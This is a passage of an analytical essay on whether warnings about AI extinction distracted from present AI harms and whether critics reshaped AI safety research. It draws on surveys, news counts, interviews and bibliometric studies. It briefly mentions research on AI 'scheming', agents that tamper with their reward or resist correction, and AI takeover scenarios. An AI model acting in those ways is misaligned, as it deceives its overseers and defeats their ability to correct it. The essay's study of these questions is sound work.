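Participants then rated the risks and benefits of AI. In Study 1, they rated "capability", meaning how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that people's answers mixed up how likely a harm was with how bad it would be, so in Study 2 participants gave separate ratings for likelihood within ten years and impact if the harm occurred. In Study 3, they rated capability, likelihood and impact.

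The table shows how much the existential-risk headlines changed the average rating. The P-values in brackets are adjusted because a few of the 69 hypotheses registered in advance would look significant by chance. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05.

| What people rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–5 | +0.28 (<0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
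| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1–5 | +0.18 (<0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 1–10 | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate risks | 1–10 | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. If this had distracted them from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen. The only fall was a 0.42-point drop in perceived impact in Study 2, which narrowly missed statistical significance. It did not reappear in Study 3, which was partly an attempt to replicate Study 2. A simple average of the two estimates is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, which is small even if it's real.

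Participants in Study 3 also rated immediate risks well above existential ones for capability and likelihood, and about the same for impact, whichever headlines they had read. The ten-year wording may explain part of the gap in likelihood, since someone can fear extinction from AI without expecting it that soon.

The main weakness of the experiments is that participants can rate both dangers a nine without having to choose between them. Studies 1 and 2 did include a ranking, but Hoes and Gilardi tested the distraction hypothesis on the ratings and left the ranking out of Study 3. Five headlines are also little exposure compared with the months of coverage that followed the pause letter in 2023.

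Hoes described the result cautiously in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* went much further, declaring that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The paper's title suggests the same conclusion, but the experiments support it only for readers' worries.

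### Worry and attention

*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) compared the hypothesis that people have a limited capacity for worry with the hypothesis that they have a limited capacity for attention. As COVID-19 took up more of people's worry and attention in the United States, Italy and China, they paid less attention to climate change but worried about it no less.

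*COVID 19 climate change and the finite pool of worry* (2022) provides some contrary evidence. It found that tweets about climate change expressed less fear and anger when COVID-19 cases and deaths rose. But the mood of people who tweet about climate change is only a rough guide to what other people worry about.

The ratings in the headline experiments measure something closer to worry than to attention. If AI resembles the climate case, readers might still call biased algorithms a serious problem while reading and talking about them less. The comparison is imperfect because two dangers from the same technology are more closely connected than a virus and climate change, and news about one may draw attention to the other.

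### Searches, grants and news stories

In *Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI*, Grunewald (2023) compared several indicators of attention before and after existential risk became prominent in spring 2023. Grunewald works in AI governance and discloses being closer to the safety camp than to its critics.

Google searches for AI ethics researchers and organisations mostly held steady or rose, and AI ethics advocates gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before. Grunewald also estimated how interest in existential risk affected other searches, controlling for general interest in AI. When searches for existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of their usual variation), searches for copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations, while searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3. Most of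 the other effects were indistinguishable from zero. The estimates are valid only if nothing unmeasured affected both kinds of search, which Grunewald concedes is unlikely.

Funding for work on current harms also continued. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, nearly four times as much per year. Its grants to DAIR, Gebru's institute, went from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on current harms.

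On policy, Grunewald pointed to President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which addressed bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and to bills in Congress on deepfakes and workers' rights. President Trump has since rescinded the order. The British AI Safety Summit fitted the critics' account better, because three of its four roundtables on risks were related to existential risk. Grunewald counted this as some evidence that existential risk crowds out other concerns, but weaker evidence than the executive order, since an international summit has reason to focus on global dangers.

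This makes it unlikely that AI ethics groups quickly lose their audience and donors, as the most severe version of the distraction argument holds. Milder versions remain possible, because ChatGPT was raising interest in everything to do with AI at the same time. Ford's support for the Algorithmic Justice League might have grown faster without the talk of extinction, or it might not have grown at all. Foundations also take months to approve a grant, so some of the 2023 decisions may predate the surge of interest in existential risk.

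A later and much larger count of news stories, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), covers 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries that reported harms or risks from AI between January 2022 and October 2024. Existential risks came up in 7.2% of them, compared with 13.0% for bias and discrimination, 13.6% for privacy and about 25% for economic risks such as lost jobs. Environmental harm, another present-day concern of the critics, appeared in only 1.9%, but the data don't link this neglect to stories about extinction. The sample leaves out paywalled articles, and the language model that sorted the articles put about 15% of a test sample into clearly wrong categories.

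Such counts depend heavily on how researchers define the categories. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) drew on the same news database for six countries and found "AI system safety, failures and limitations" in 20% of American articles. That category includes both human extinction and chatbots whose guardrails break easily. Right-leaning American outlets concentrated on extinction and loss of control, while left-leaning ones concentrated on unreliable products. Quoting the 20% as the share of articles about extinction would overstate that share roughly threefold.

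Both counts also pool almost three years of coverage, so they can't show whether present harms received less attention when extinction became big news. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) did follow a debate over time, but it covered only 74 opinion pieces about AI, published in Swedish newspapers up to October 2023. Short-term risks were central to 31 of them and long-term risks to 11, while the other 32 made no core argument about risk. Warnings about both became more common after ChatGPT, but those about short-term risks increased faster. No politician or campaign group wrote about long-term risk, and one mathematician accounted for four of the 11 pieces. One of the researchers had co-written a piece in the sample, whose headline means "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems", and had a colleague classify it.

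The leading American newspapers also seem to have kept their focus on the present. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) studied 208 articles from the year to June 2022, before ChatGPT, and found more coverage of everyday uses and current impacts than of speculative futures. *Framing Generative AI* (Lee and Park, 2026) found that the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* most often discussed the societal and economic impacts of generative AI. The two studies coded different things, so this is only a loose before-and-after comparison.

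Present harms also dominate the fears people report, but these aren't always the harms that AI ethics researchers study. In *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025), 330 Americans described their fears in their own words. They mentioned lost jobs 144 times, uncontrollable AI 49 times and bias 26 times. If the public's concern about present harms is mainly about unemployment, it may do little to reassure researchers who work on discrimination.

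Warnings of extinction also do little to mobilise people. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents, and existential risk came last in every demographic group, while risks to jobs and children did best. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a randomised trial from March 2026, in which Social Change Lab measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about different AI harms. Extinction scored lowest, at 14 out of 100. A message this weak probably doesn't distract most people from other concerns. It could still affect priorities a great deal if the few people it persuades run foundations or government departments.

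### Funders, legislators and editors

Critics were often worried about distraction among regulators, policymakers and researchers. An essay in Noema warned that fear of extinction could distract "regulators, the public and other AI researchers". Grunewald quotes Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, saying that putting hypothetical harms first "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". The House of Lords also said that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The headline experiments tested only the public, so *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, treats them as evidence against distraction in individuals and leaves open whether funding, expertise and regulatory attention are diverted.

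A reader can take a second danger seriously without neglecting the first, but a Senate subcommittee has limited hearing time and must leave some topics out. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines six Senate subcommittee hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024, listing who testified and coding the themes of their testimony. This method can show which witnesses and themes got onto the agenda, but not what senators would have discussed if nobody had mentioned extinction.

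Even when a calendar is fixed, the time spent on one AI harm might come from a subject unrelated to AI rather than from another AI harm. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) responds similarly to the claim that talk of extinction distracts people by feeding hype and investment. It argues that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and that more investment wouldn't necessarily stop anyone from dealing with present harms.

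An experiment on decision-makers could get closer to an answer. *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, for example, reports surveys of such people from 2022 and 2023. Researchers could recruit 600 legislative staff and randomly assign each a briefing on extinction risk, AI in general or an unrelated subject. A month later, each staff member would divide ten hours of hearings among any subjects they liked. If those briefed on AI in general gave two hours to present AI harms and those briefed on extinction gave one, talk of extinction would have taken an hour from present harms. It would have taken no time from them if both groups gave two hours and the time for extinction came out of farm policy.

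Choices about hypothetical hearings may not match real decisions, so researchers would need to check those too. *CoCoHD* (2024), an open dataset of congressional committee hearings, could help them see whether committees that heard testimony about extinction later spent less time on discrimination than similar committees that hadn't. At a newspaper, they could track whether reporters assigned to extinction stories stop covering biased software, and whether colleagues take over that coverage. At a foundation, they would need the rejected applications as well as the grants, because a list of grants doesn't show which applicants were turned down.

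The distraction argument could have changed research agendas whether or not it was true, and these experiments had not yet been run in 2023, when critics pressed it hardest. A laboratory that took up work on present harms because it thought the public would otherwise stop caring about them acted on a premise that the data don't support. The decision may still have been a good one, since biased hiring software is worth studying even if nobody is distracted from it. A foundation worried about where its own money was going, or a legislator worried about limited legislative time, had a more defensible reason to change course, because the evidence on readers doesn't show that those worries were mistaken.

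## Fieldwork and testimony from inside the field

The distraction argument could change the research agenda only if the people who set that agenda heard it and took it seriously. Evidence of whether they did comes from researchers who have studied the safety community up close and from its members' accounts of their own work, since experiments on newspaper readers can't show this.

### A study of the community

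In the most detailed study, a 2024 paper in *First Monday*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues described AI safety as a single "epistemic community". The paper grew out of one of two projects that Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, lists for Ahmed and four colleagues there. The other project looked at how people who work on alignment (making AI systems act in line with human values) spend their working days.

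Ahmed explained the paper's origins to Hendrix (2024) in the podcast *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried was giving away money through the FTX Future Fund, and Ahmed expected the money to boost a tight-knit group that had long been on the edge of academic AI events. The researchers began with the fund's grantees and asked which social, intellectual and organisational practices keep the community going. They analysed four: career advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that these practices reinforce one another, and that members carry the community's ideas into companies, universities and policy organisations.

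Ahmed asked the co-authors why the study would matter if the whole community dissolved by 2023. The community kept growing even after it lost FTX, a large donor, to scandal and bankruptcy in November 2022.

The paper also reviews public critiques of the community and concludes that the community has remained influential despite them. It doesn't measure whether the community changed what it studies, which could have happened even as it stayed influential.

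Ahmed is a critic of AI safety and told Hendrix that its "manufactured urgency" was pushing policymakers towards rules that might change nothing. The paper appeared in the same special issue as Gebru and Torres's paper on TESCREAL. According to the editors, contributors to the issue peer-reviewed one another's work because earlier reviewers elsewhere had told several of them to be less negative or not to write about power. As a result, like-minded colleagues reviewed this paper about an insular community.

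Later descriptions of the community add less than they seem to, because they draw on the same research by Ahmed and colleagues. Silva and Oduro were summarising it when they called the community "dynamic, yet insular" in November 2026, and the Science & Justice Research Center (2025) was announcing a talk by Ahmed on the same four practices. The research began in 2022, and the field has attracted many newcomers since. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years.

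Shazeda Ahmed's interviews with alignment researchers complicate the critics' picture. In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed called most of them "very earnest" and said that not all were effective altruists or longtermists. Ahmed had also met people wearing effective altruist merchandise who said they liked the community but didn't really share the ideas, and arguments against longtermism are unlikely to sway people who joined for that reason.

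### How a critique gets in or drops out

Ahmed and colleagues describe how ideas spread through these four practices. One can also ask how each practice would affect a critic's complaint that safety researchers neglect discrimination.

80,000 Hours, the careers organisation, ranks problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness (how few people already work on them). Ahmed told Overthink that the organisation's early case for AI safety was that everybody was working on ethics and nobody on existential risk. Suppose a student reads Gebru and asks an adviser whether to study discrimination instead. The adviser can agree that discrimination is serious and still recommend safety, because more people already work on discrimination and one more person would do more good in safety.

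The same test could also support the critique. Suppose an extra person's value is a problem's importance divided by the number of people working on it. To use invented numbers, if extinction has an importance of 10 and 100 researchers, and discrimination has an importance of 1 and 1,000 researchers, the extra person is worth 100 times as much in safety. If safety grows to 10,000 researchers, the advantage disappears. Ahmed argues that safety is no longer neglected, and the advisers' own method obliges them to take that objection seriously. They could still answer that extinction is a thousand times more important than discrimination, which would restore the hundredfold advantage.

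Discussion on the web forum LessWrong is quick and, according to Transformer, more detailed and good-natured than most academic exchanges. The Alignment Forum is more selective. Newcomers must earn its members' trust, usually through good posts on LessWrong, and the moderators say that working on alignment professionally isn't enough. An ethicist would therefore have to win over the rationalist community before addressing the specialists.

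Effective altruists do discuss criticism from their own members. In January 2023 a group calling itself ConcernedEAs posted "Doing EA Better", a 70-minute read arguing that the movement was homogeneous, hierarchical and insular. EA Forum's *Community epistemic health* page lists it with 270 points and 384 comments, which shows that many people engaged with the post but not that anyone acted differently afterwards. Ahmed complained to Hendrix that there is now "more critique of this community, but there's no accountability". Ahmed and some colleagues had also seen forum users suggest leaving out a project's connection to effective altruism, which would respond to a critique of ideology by changing the project's description but not the project itself.

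Forecasters turn disagreements into probabilities and dates. This suits critics who think AI progress will stall, because they can give a number and later be proved right. In 2024, Ahmed wondered what people who expected either disaster or utopia within three to five years would say afterward. That's a fair test, though after two more years of rapid progress it looks less likely to embarrass them than it did then. Forecasting has no obvious place for the complaint that a hiring system is unjust, because that isn't a prediction that can be checked on a given date. It also can't settle the dispute over extinction, because no one would survive to confirm a correct prediction of it.

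Safety researchers also told David Krueger, whose 2023 post on why they avoid mainstream venues was discussed earlier, that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to write them. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that conferences are also too slow, since even the fastest take about three months, which at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. When researchers skip these venues, outsiders don't get to object before the work spreads. Language researchers complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability keep reinventing existing methods.

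Formal review wouldn't necessarily admit the critics' work, though, since it was reviewers for academic venues who told the *First Monday* contributors to tone down their papers. Companies also screen research. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff reviewed papers closely before publication, that most comments from outside the research team were about how things would look, and that people avoided projects they didn't expect to get cleared. This is one anonymous account, but if it's accurate, a researcher there might fully accept a critique and still not act on it, for reasons unrelated to longtermism.

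The AI safety field can also influence researchers outside it. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 about why academics who study language were taking up mechanistic interpretability: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza."

**Prize competitions** look like the most open of the four, since some sponsors pay people to disagree with them. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund announced an AI Worldview Prize, and another contest offered $13,000 for changing the organisers' minds about whom to fund. But the sponsor sets the question and picks the winner. A critic might win by arguing that the probability of catastrophe is 1% rather than 10%, but it's hard to see how one would win by arguing that a cryptocurrency billionaire's foundation shouldn't decide what counts as a catastrophe. The Future Fund dissolved after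 FTX went bankrupt, before anyone could see how it would treat an argument against its own grants.

### What members said had gone wrong

*Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports interviews with 17 safety experts conducted between March 2023 and February 2024, when outsiders were pressing the distraction argument hardest. FAR.AI, a non-profit that does safety research, published the interviews. One of McLean's questions was whether the community had made any big mistakes.

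| Mistake | People who raised it |
|---|---|
| Relying too much on abstract theoretical arguments | 9 |
| Being too insular | 8 |
| Communicating badly with the wider world | 6 |
| Helping to bring about OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind | 5 |
| Thinking too little for themselves | 4 |
| Being too cosy with the leading AI companies | 3 |
| Calling for a pause in AI development | 3 |
| Underrating public outreach and government policy | 3 |

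Much of the testimony from inside the field could have come from its outside critics. Alex Turner objected to long arguments built on loose analogies that nobody tried to test. Daniel Filan said that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might suspect that something had gone wrong. Holly Elmore said that longtermism was developed basically so that AI safety would come out as the most important cause, a harsher claim than some of what Torres has written.

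Of the eight people who called the field insular, only two criticised how it had treated AI ethics, which was the complaint closest to the AI ethics researchers' own. They said that many colleagues had dismissed racism, sexism and concentrated power because they considered extinction infinitely more important. Adam Gleave argued that people in the two fields often want the same things, such as independent audits, and that stopping a language model from saying toxic things is a good test of whether anyone can align it. A safety researcher could work on toxicity for that reason without changing their beliefs about what matters most. Others wanted the field to learn from different outsiders. Gillian Hadfield said that safety researchers treat "human values" as a list everyone could agree on, whereas social scientists see norms as the product of how people behave towards one another.

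Elmore suspected that the insularity was deliberate and that rationalists had wanted to work only with people who saw things their way. She remembered some of them complaining that too many stupid or irrational newcomers were arriving. If she's right, better arguments from outside won't help much.

McLean rightly asks readers not to put much weight on the results. The counts are minimums, because not every subject came up in every interview. McLean chose people partly for seniority and partly because they were easy to reach, and nobody from MIRI was available, although several interviewees criticised it. Even if the sample had been random, two people out of 17 would be compatible with a share of anywhere from about 3% to a third of the field. Gleave, who made the case for working with AI ethics, founded FAR.AI and commented on drafts of the write-up. Most importantly for judging the critics'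 influence, McLean asked people what had gone wrong but not where they had got the idea.

### Who changed course, and why

Some of the interviewees thought the field's older ideas were out of date because of how AI models had developed. Evan Hubinger defended MIRI's theoretical research because there were no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on at the time, but said that now "the best work to do is all empirical". Outsiders had long complained that the field was speculative, but Hubinger, a well-known member of it, explained a move away from theory without mentioning them. Turner argued that the assumptions behind the standard story of an AI takeover no longer hold, because language models usually understand what people mean rather than misinterpreting every request like a genie. Both accounts favour the rival explanation that better models changed the agenda.

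McLean's own change of mind came instead from the interviewees, whose arguments overcame McLean's worry that research into how AI works might mostly help companies build it faster. But the interviewees were all insiders, who had to take existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously to be interviewed.

That condition excludes anyone the critics persuaded completely. Torres spent ten years in the movement, where much of that work was on AI safety, and told Hendrix about now focusing more on AI ethics and social justice. This is the clearest named case of someone's research changing in the direction the critics wanted. But Torres didn't credit a particular critique, and had earlier cited reading about violent utopian movements as one reason for leaving longtermism. A survey of current safety researchers would miss people like Torres, and so would make criticism look less effective than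 it is.

Other testimony describes criticism that didn't work. One advocate of more political campaigning showed several of the field's grantmakers a draft critique, whose main complaint was that they judged political grants without political experts on staff. By the advocate's account, they helpfully corrected factual errors, but none answered the main complaint satisfactorily. The grantmakers might describe the exchange differently. A critique can easily fail this way because everyone involved can feel that they engaged with it.

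Other cases are ambiguous. Transformer quotes Dan Hendrycks criticizing the field's enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability, and soon afterward mentions that Google DeepMind had just pulled back from some of its work in that area. The change went in the direction Hendrycks wanted, but the article gives no reason for it, and Hendrycks is an insider.

Open Philanthropy's 2020 and 2023 surveys asked what had drawn people into the work, and the most common answers were groups and writers within the movement. These answers don't show whether outside critiques changed what people worked on. Someone who joined because of a university group, for example, might have changed projects later because of an article by Gebru.

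Even a survey that asked directly would rely on people knowing their own motives. Ole Jorgensen told McLean that there were probably lots of people "deferring when they don't even realize they're deferring". He meant deferring to the movement's leaders, but people who don't notice that influence probably don't notice a critic's either. A researcher might read in 2021 that language models reproduce prejudice, forget the article, and two years later find it obvious that one should test real models. Asked why, the researcher would truthfully say that the models had got better, but would leave out the article's influence. Testimony like Hubinger's is therefore good evidence that better models mattered, but weaker evidence that critics didn't.

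### Self-criticism and a proposed remedy

The complaint about insularity was already familiar when Transformer published its article on the subject, after Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The article is most useful for explaining that insularity persists because it saves time. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently been choosing people for a new team, said that he had to vet applicants he didn't know, and that it was much easier to take someone he already knew. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, has hired people from AI companies, Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours. In a network this dense, a critique could spread very quickly if it convinces a few central people, but may go nowhere if it doesn't reach them.

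Transformer also describes a paper by researchers who take the risks seriously but criticise research on "scheming", meaning AI systems that secretly pursue their own aims. They compare it to the work of scientists who tried to teach apes language some 50 years ago and read too much into what the animals did. They argue that concerned researchers may over-interpret signs of rogue behaviour, especially when a small set of overlapping authors writes most of the papers. This critique is narrow enough for laboratories to use in designing better experiments, but it wouldn't lead anyone to switch from studying scheming to studying discrimination.

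In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University turns such complaints into a proposed code of eight principles. Navaie accepts the field's concern with catastrophe and argues that it calls for stricter standards of evidence than ordinary AI research. Under the code, researchers should register their hypotheses in advance, report failures, disclose conflicts of interest, and have an independent team try to break any major safety claim, among other requirements. The standards rise with the stakes, so researchers doing exploratory work mainly have to label their conjectures, while claims used to justify releasing a model must satisfy all eight principles. Researchers may withhold dangerous material, but a committee with an outside member has to record the reason and set a date or condition for reconsidering.

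Navaie presents the code partly as an answer to Ahmed and colleagues. They found a community that relies on trust and reputation, so the code would require evidence that strangers can check. Because they also found that a small group has great influence on policy, it would require that group to document its claims and publish attempts to refute them. Proposals for safety research rarely acknowledge an outside critique this openly, although Navaie draws at least as much on aviation and nuclear engineering.

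The evidence that the field needs such a code is suggestive but thin. In a pilot, Navaie alone checked ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim, while nine discussed their limitations properly. Navaie separately scored eight influential papers against the code from 0 to 2, and a second person checked three of them. Navaie writes that independent verification scored near zero in every group of papers, but the averages in the paper's table are 0.75, 0, 1 and 1.

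The code would give critics who doubt a result about deceptive models the data and a right to challenge the finding. It wouldn't help critics who want research on wage theft, because it governs how researchers support their claims and leaves them free to choose the subject.

When Navaie published the code in July 2026, its adoption was only a plan. Navaie proposes testing it in four stages, the last of which is a trial with a conference, funder or laboratory. Until then, the code is "not a validated intervention". Navaie also explains that laboratories are unlikely to volunteer, because one that adopted the code alone would take on the burden of disclosure and hostile replication while its competitors did not. Conferences could get around this by requiring compliance for acceptance, and regulators could do so by writing it into their rules. Funders could set aside 5–10% of their safety research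 budgets for attempts to refute prominent claims. Coefficient Giving, the field's dominant funder, could do much of this alone, so the concentration of money that critics object to may be the quickest way to address one of their complaints.

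## What publication data show

Papers are dated, so they can show when researchers changed subjects even if nobody remembers why. Bibliometric studies can find these changes by counting and comparing a field's papers, authors, words or citations. If outside critics changed AI safety research, safety papers should have taken up the critics' subjects, or at least argued with the critics. Joint papers would be a weaker sign, since few people write papers with someone who is attacking their field.

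### Safety research up to 2023

Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh's 2026 comparison of safety and ethics papers grew out of their earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025). For the review, they searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for papers that combined a term for AI or machine learning with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They also traced references from 11 influential papers. They found 2,783 candidates and kept 383.

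Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted the 383 papers by the kind of risk each addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, for example a classifier that fails when some of its training data carry the wrong labels. The next largest dealt with a lack of monitoring, which covers privacy violations and models whose workings nobody understands. The smallest of the eight groups, "undesirable behaviour", contained the few papers that directly discuss existential risk, along with mathematical work on agents that tamper with their own reward or resist correction. They concluded that people are wrong to associate AI safety primarily with existential risk.

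That conclusion depends heavily on the search terms. "Robust" is a common word in statistics, so a search for it returns papers by engineers who may never have heard of longtermism. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that the review also left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where much of the work the critics objected to appeared. Even if the review describes the journals accurately, the critics could still be right about the movement that Open Philanthropy funded.

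The review is more useful as a baseline. Its search ended on 1 November 2023, and peer review takes months, so few of these papers can have been written in response to that year's arguments. Yet most already dealt with failures of ordinary, existing systems. A finding in 2026 that most safety papers concern existing systems would therefore not be evidence, on its own, that the critics succeeded.

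### How often the two fields discuss each other

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 3,555 papers for their newer comparison, which they revised in October 2026. The ethics half consists of the 1,775 papers published at AIES and FAccT since 2018. The safety half has 1,780 papers and combines the earlier review's collection with work from 35 laboratories and other sources, retrieved up to July 2025.

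An AI model then gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. "Engagement" measures how directly a paper discusses the other field's positions or the quarrel between the fields. "Integration" measures how far it brings the two fields' concerns into a single framework. Counting 3 and 4 as high gives four modes:

- **Radical confrontation** (high engagement, low integration). A paper argues at length that fear of runaway AI misleads regulators, and takes nothing from safety research.
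- **Critical bridging** (both high). A paper sets out what the fields disagree about, then proposes an audit that tests a model for both bias and deception.
- **Compartmentalised coexistence** (low engagement, high integration). A paper treats fairness and robustness as connected problems but never discusses the disagreement.
- **Disengagement** (both low). A paper on noisy data mentions the other field in passing or leaves it out.

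The results below omit 19 papers whose full text was unavailable.

| Mode | Ethics papers | Safety papers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | 26 (1.48%) | 6 (0.34%) | 32 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | 24 (1.36%) | 48 (2.71%) | 72 |
| Critical bridging | 21 (1.19%) | 38 (2.14%) | 59 |
| Disengagement | 96.0% | 94.8% | 3,373 (95.4%) |

The bottom row records silence about the dispute, which does not prove that safety researchers ignored their critics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh encourage that reading a little by defining disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but the scores cannot detect intent. By their account, the typical disengaged paper is a narrow technical or empirical contribution, whose author may have had no reason to bring up the dispute.

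A bigger problem is that the 95.4% measures how rarely the fields argue with each other in print, not how rarely one influences the other. Under the AI model's instructions, covering the other field's topics doesn't count as engagement. A safety paper about fairness or privacy gets the lowest engagement score unless it discusses AI ethics as a field. If a laboratory's researchers read Gebru, dropped a project on game-playing agents and spent two years measuring racial bias in chatbots, the model would probably still classify their papers as disengaged if they didn't mention the debate.

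About 60% of AI safety papers never mention AI ethics, while 75% of AI ethics papers never mention AI safety. Most of the references are superficial, since 34% of all safety papers and 21% of all ethics papers mention the other field but still count as disengaged.

Safety researchers may mention ethics more often because critics made it hard to ignore. But "ethics" is also the more familiar word, and some machine-learning conferences have asked authors to discuss the social impact of their work, which gives them a reason to add a sentence about bias. A breakdown by year would help separate these explanations, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh report the modes for the period as a whole.

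Ethics papers are over four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational. This fits the history, in which most complaints came from the ethics side. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote an unnamed ethics paper that calls loss of control "an extremely premature set of concerns". But a courteous paper also counts as radical confrontation if it discusses the other field at length and integrates nothing. The six safety papers in this group include philosophical rebuttals of the claim that language models can't hold beliefs. With so few papers, the ratio would have fallen from over four to about three if the model had put three more safety papers here.

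Safety papers are also about twice as likely to fall into each of the two modes that bring the fields' concerns together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh speculate that the figure for coexistence may reflect recent calls for a sociotechnical approach to safety, which is the closest their study comes to crediting outside critics. They divide papers into two fields, with no separate category for "sociotechnical AI safety", the label under which a successful critique would be most likely to show up.

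### What the few engaged papers argue about

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a second AI model read the 163 papers outside the disengaged group and record which risks and remedies each paper discussed and its attitude to them. Of the 1,254 records, the model classed 71% as endorsing the risk or remedy, 26% as endorsing it with conditions, and only 1.4% as contesting it. If these classifications are correct, authors who write about the other field seldom deny outright that a danger is real, and their disagreement is milder than the public quarrel of 2023 would suggest. But nobody checked the records against an independent human reading, and a model biased towards "endorses" would overstate agreement in any literature.

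The fields overlap most often on values. About 31% of the bridging papers deal with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the disengaged papers. That makes sense because anyone who wants to train a model to follow human values has to decide whose values to use, a question ethicists also address. None of the bridging papers addresses robustness against attacks, while a fifth of the disengaged papers do.

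Engaged papers discuss discrimination more often than disengaged papers, but less often contribute research on how to address it. Between 42% and 50% of the papers in each of the three smaller modes address discrimination, exclusion or toxicity as a risk, compared with 35% of disengaged papers. Only 18% to 25% contribute ways of measuring or reducing unfairness, compared with 30% of disengaged papers. None of these differences is significant on its own, and they combine papers from both fields. If the pattern holds for safety papers, critics who wanted fairness research would have seen discrimination mentioned more often, but little of the research they wanted.

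### How far to trust the AI judge

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna to score the papers, partly because it was cheap. To check its scores, they themselves scored all 172 papers that the model had first placed outside the disengaged group and 100 that it had placed inside.

Cohen's kappa measures how much two readers agree beyond what chance would produce. If they agree on 70% of papers but would have agreed on 50% by chance, they have covered 20 of the 50 percentage points between chance and perfect agreement, so kappa is 0.4. The first comparison gave a kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, which the usual scale labels "moderate" and "fair".

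Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then read the model's explanations for the scores they disagreed with, and changed their own scores if they were persuaded. This raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. The changes may well have been correct, since a reader can miss a paragraph that the model picks up. But the revised scores were no longer independent of the model's, so the earlier, lower figures are a better guide to how well the method works.

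The check also measures false alarms better than missed papers. Even if the model had classified all 100 disengaged papers in the sample correctly, an error rate of 3% would still be plausible. Across the whole disengaged group, that rate would mean about 100 missed papers, enough to increase the 163 engaged papers by more than half. The comparison between modes is therefore shaky, but the main result holds, because over 90% of papers would still be disengaged even if the true number of engaged papers were twice as high.

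### Whether safety papers now read more like ethics papers

The best bibliometric evidence that safety research has moved towards ethics is a graph in the supplement to the same study. It uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings is cosine similarity. If each list is pictured as an arrow, cosine similarity is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

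Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the first number reflects engineering content and the second reflects social content, and the average ethics paper is at (0, 1). A safety paper at (4, 3) has a similarity of 0.6 to that average, and a later safety paper at (3, 4) has a similarity of 0.8. The later paper is closer to ethics, although its author may never have read any work by an ethicist.

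Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh computed embeddings for the papers and found that the average similarity between safety and ethics papers has risen over the years. They then compared each year's safety papers with the average of all the ethics papers, and each year's ethics papers with the average of all the safety papers. Most of the movement was in the safety papers, as one would expect if critics had influenced the field.

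They warn, however, that AI writing tools may have caused some of the recent rise. If authors in both fields use chatbots to polish their abstracts, the abstracts will sound more alike whatever they are about. But a shared style should bring both fields closer to each other, so it doesn't easily explain why the movement was one-sided, unless chatbots write more like ethicists than like engineers.

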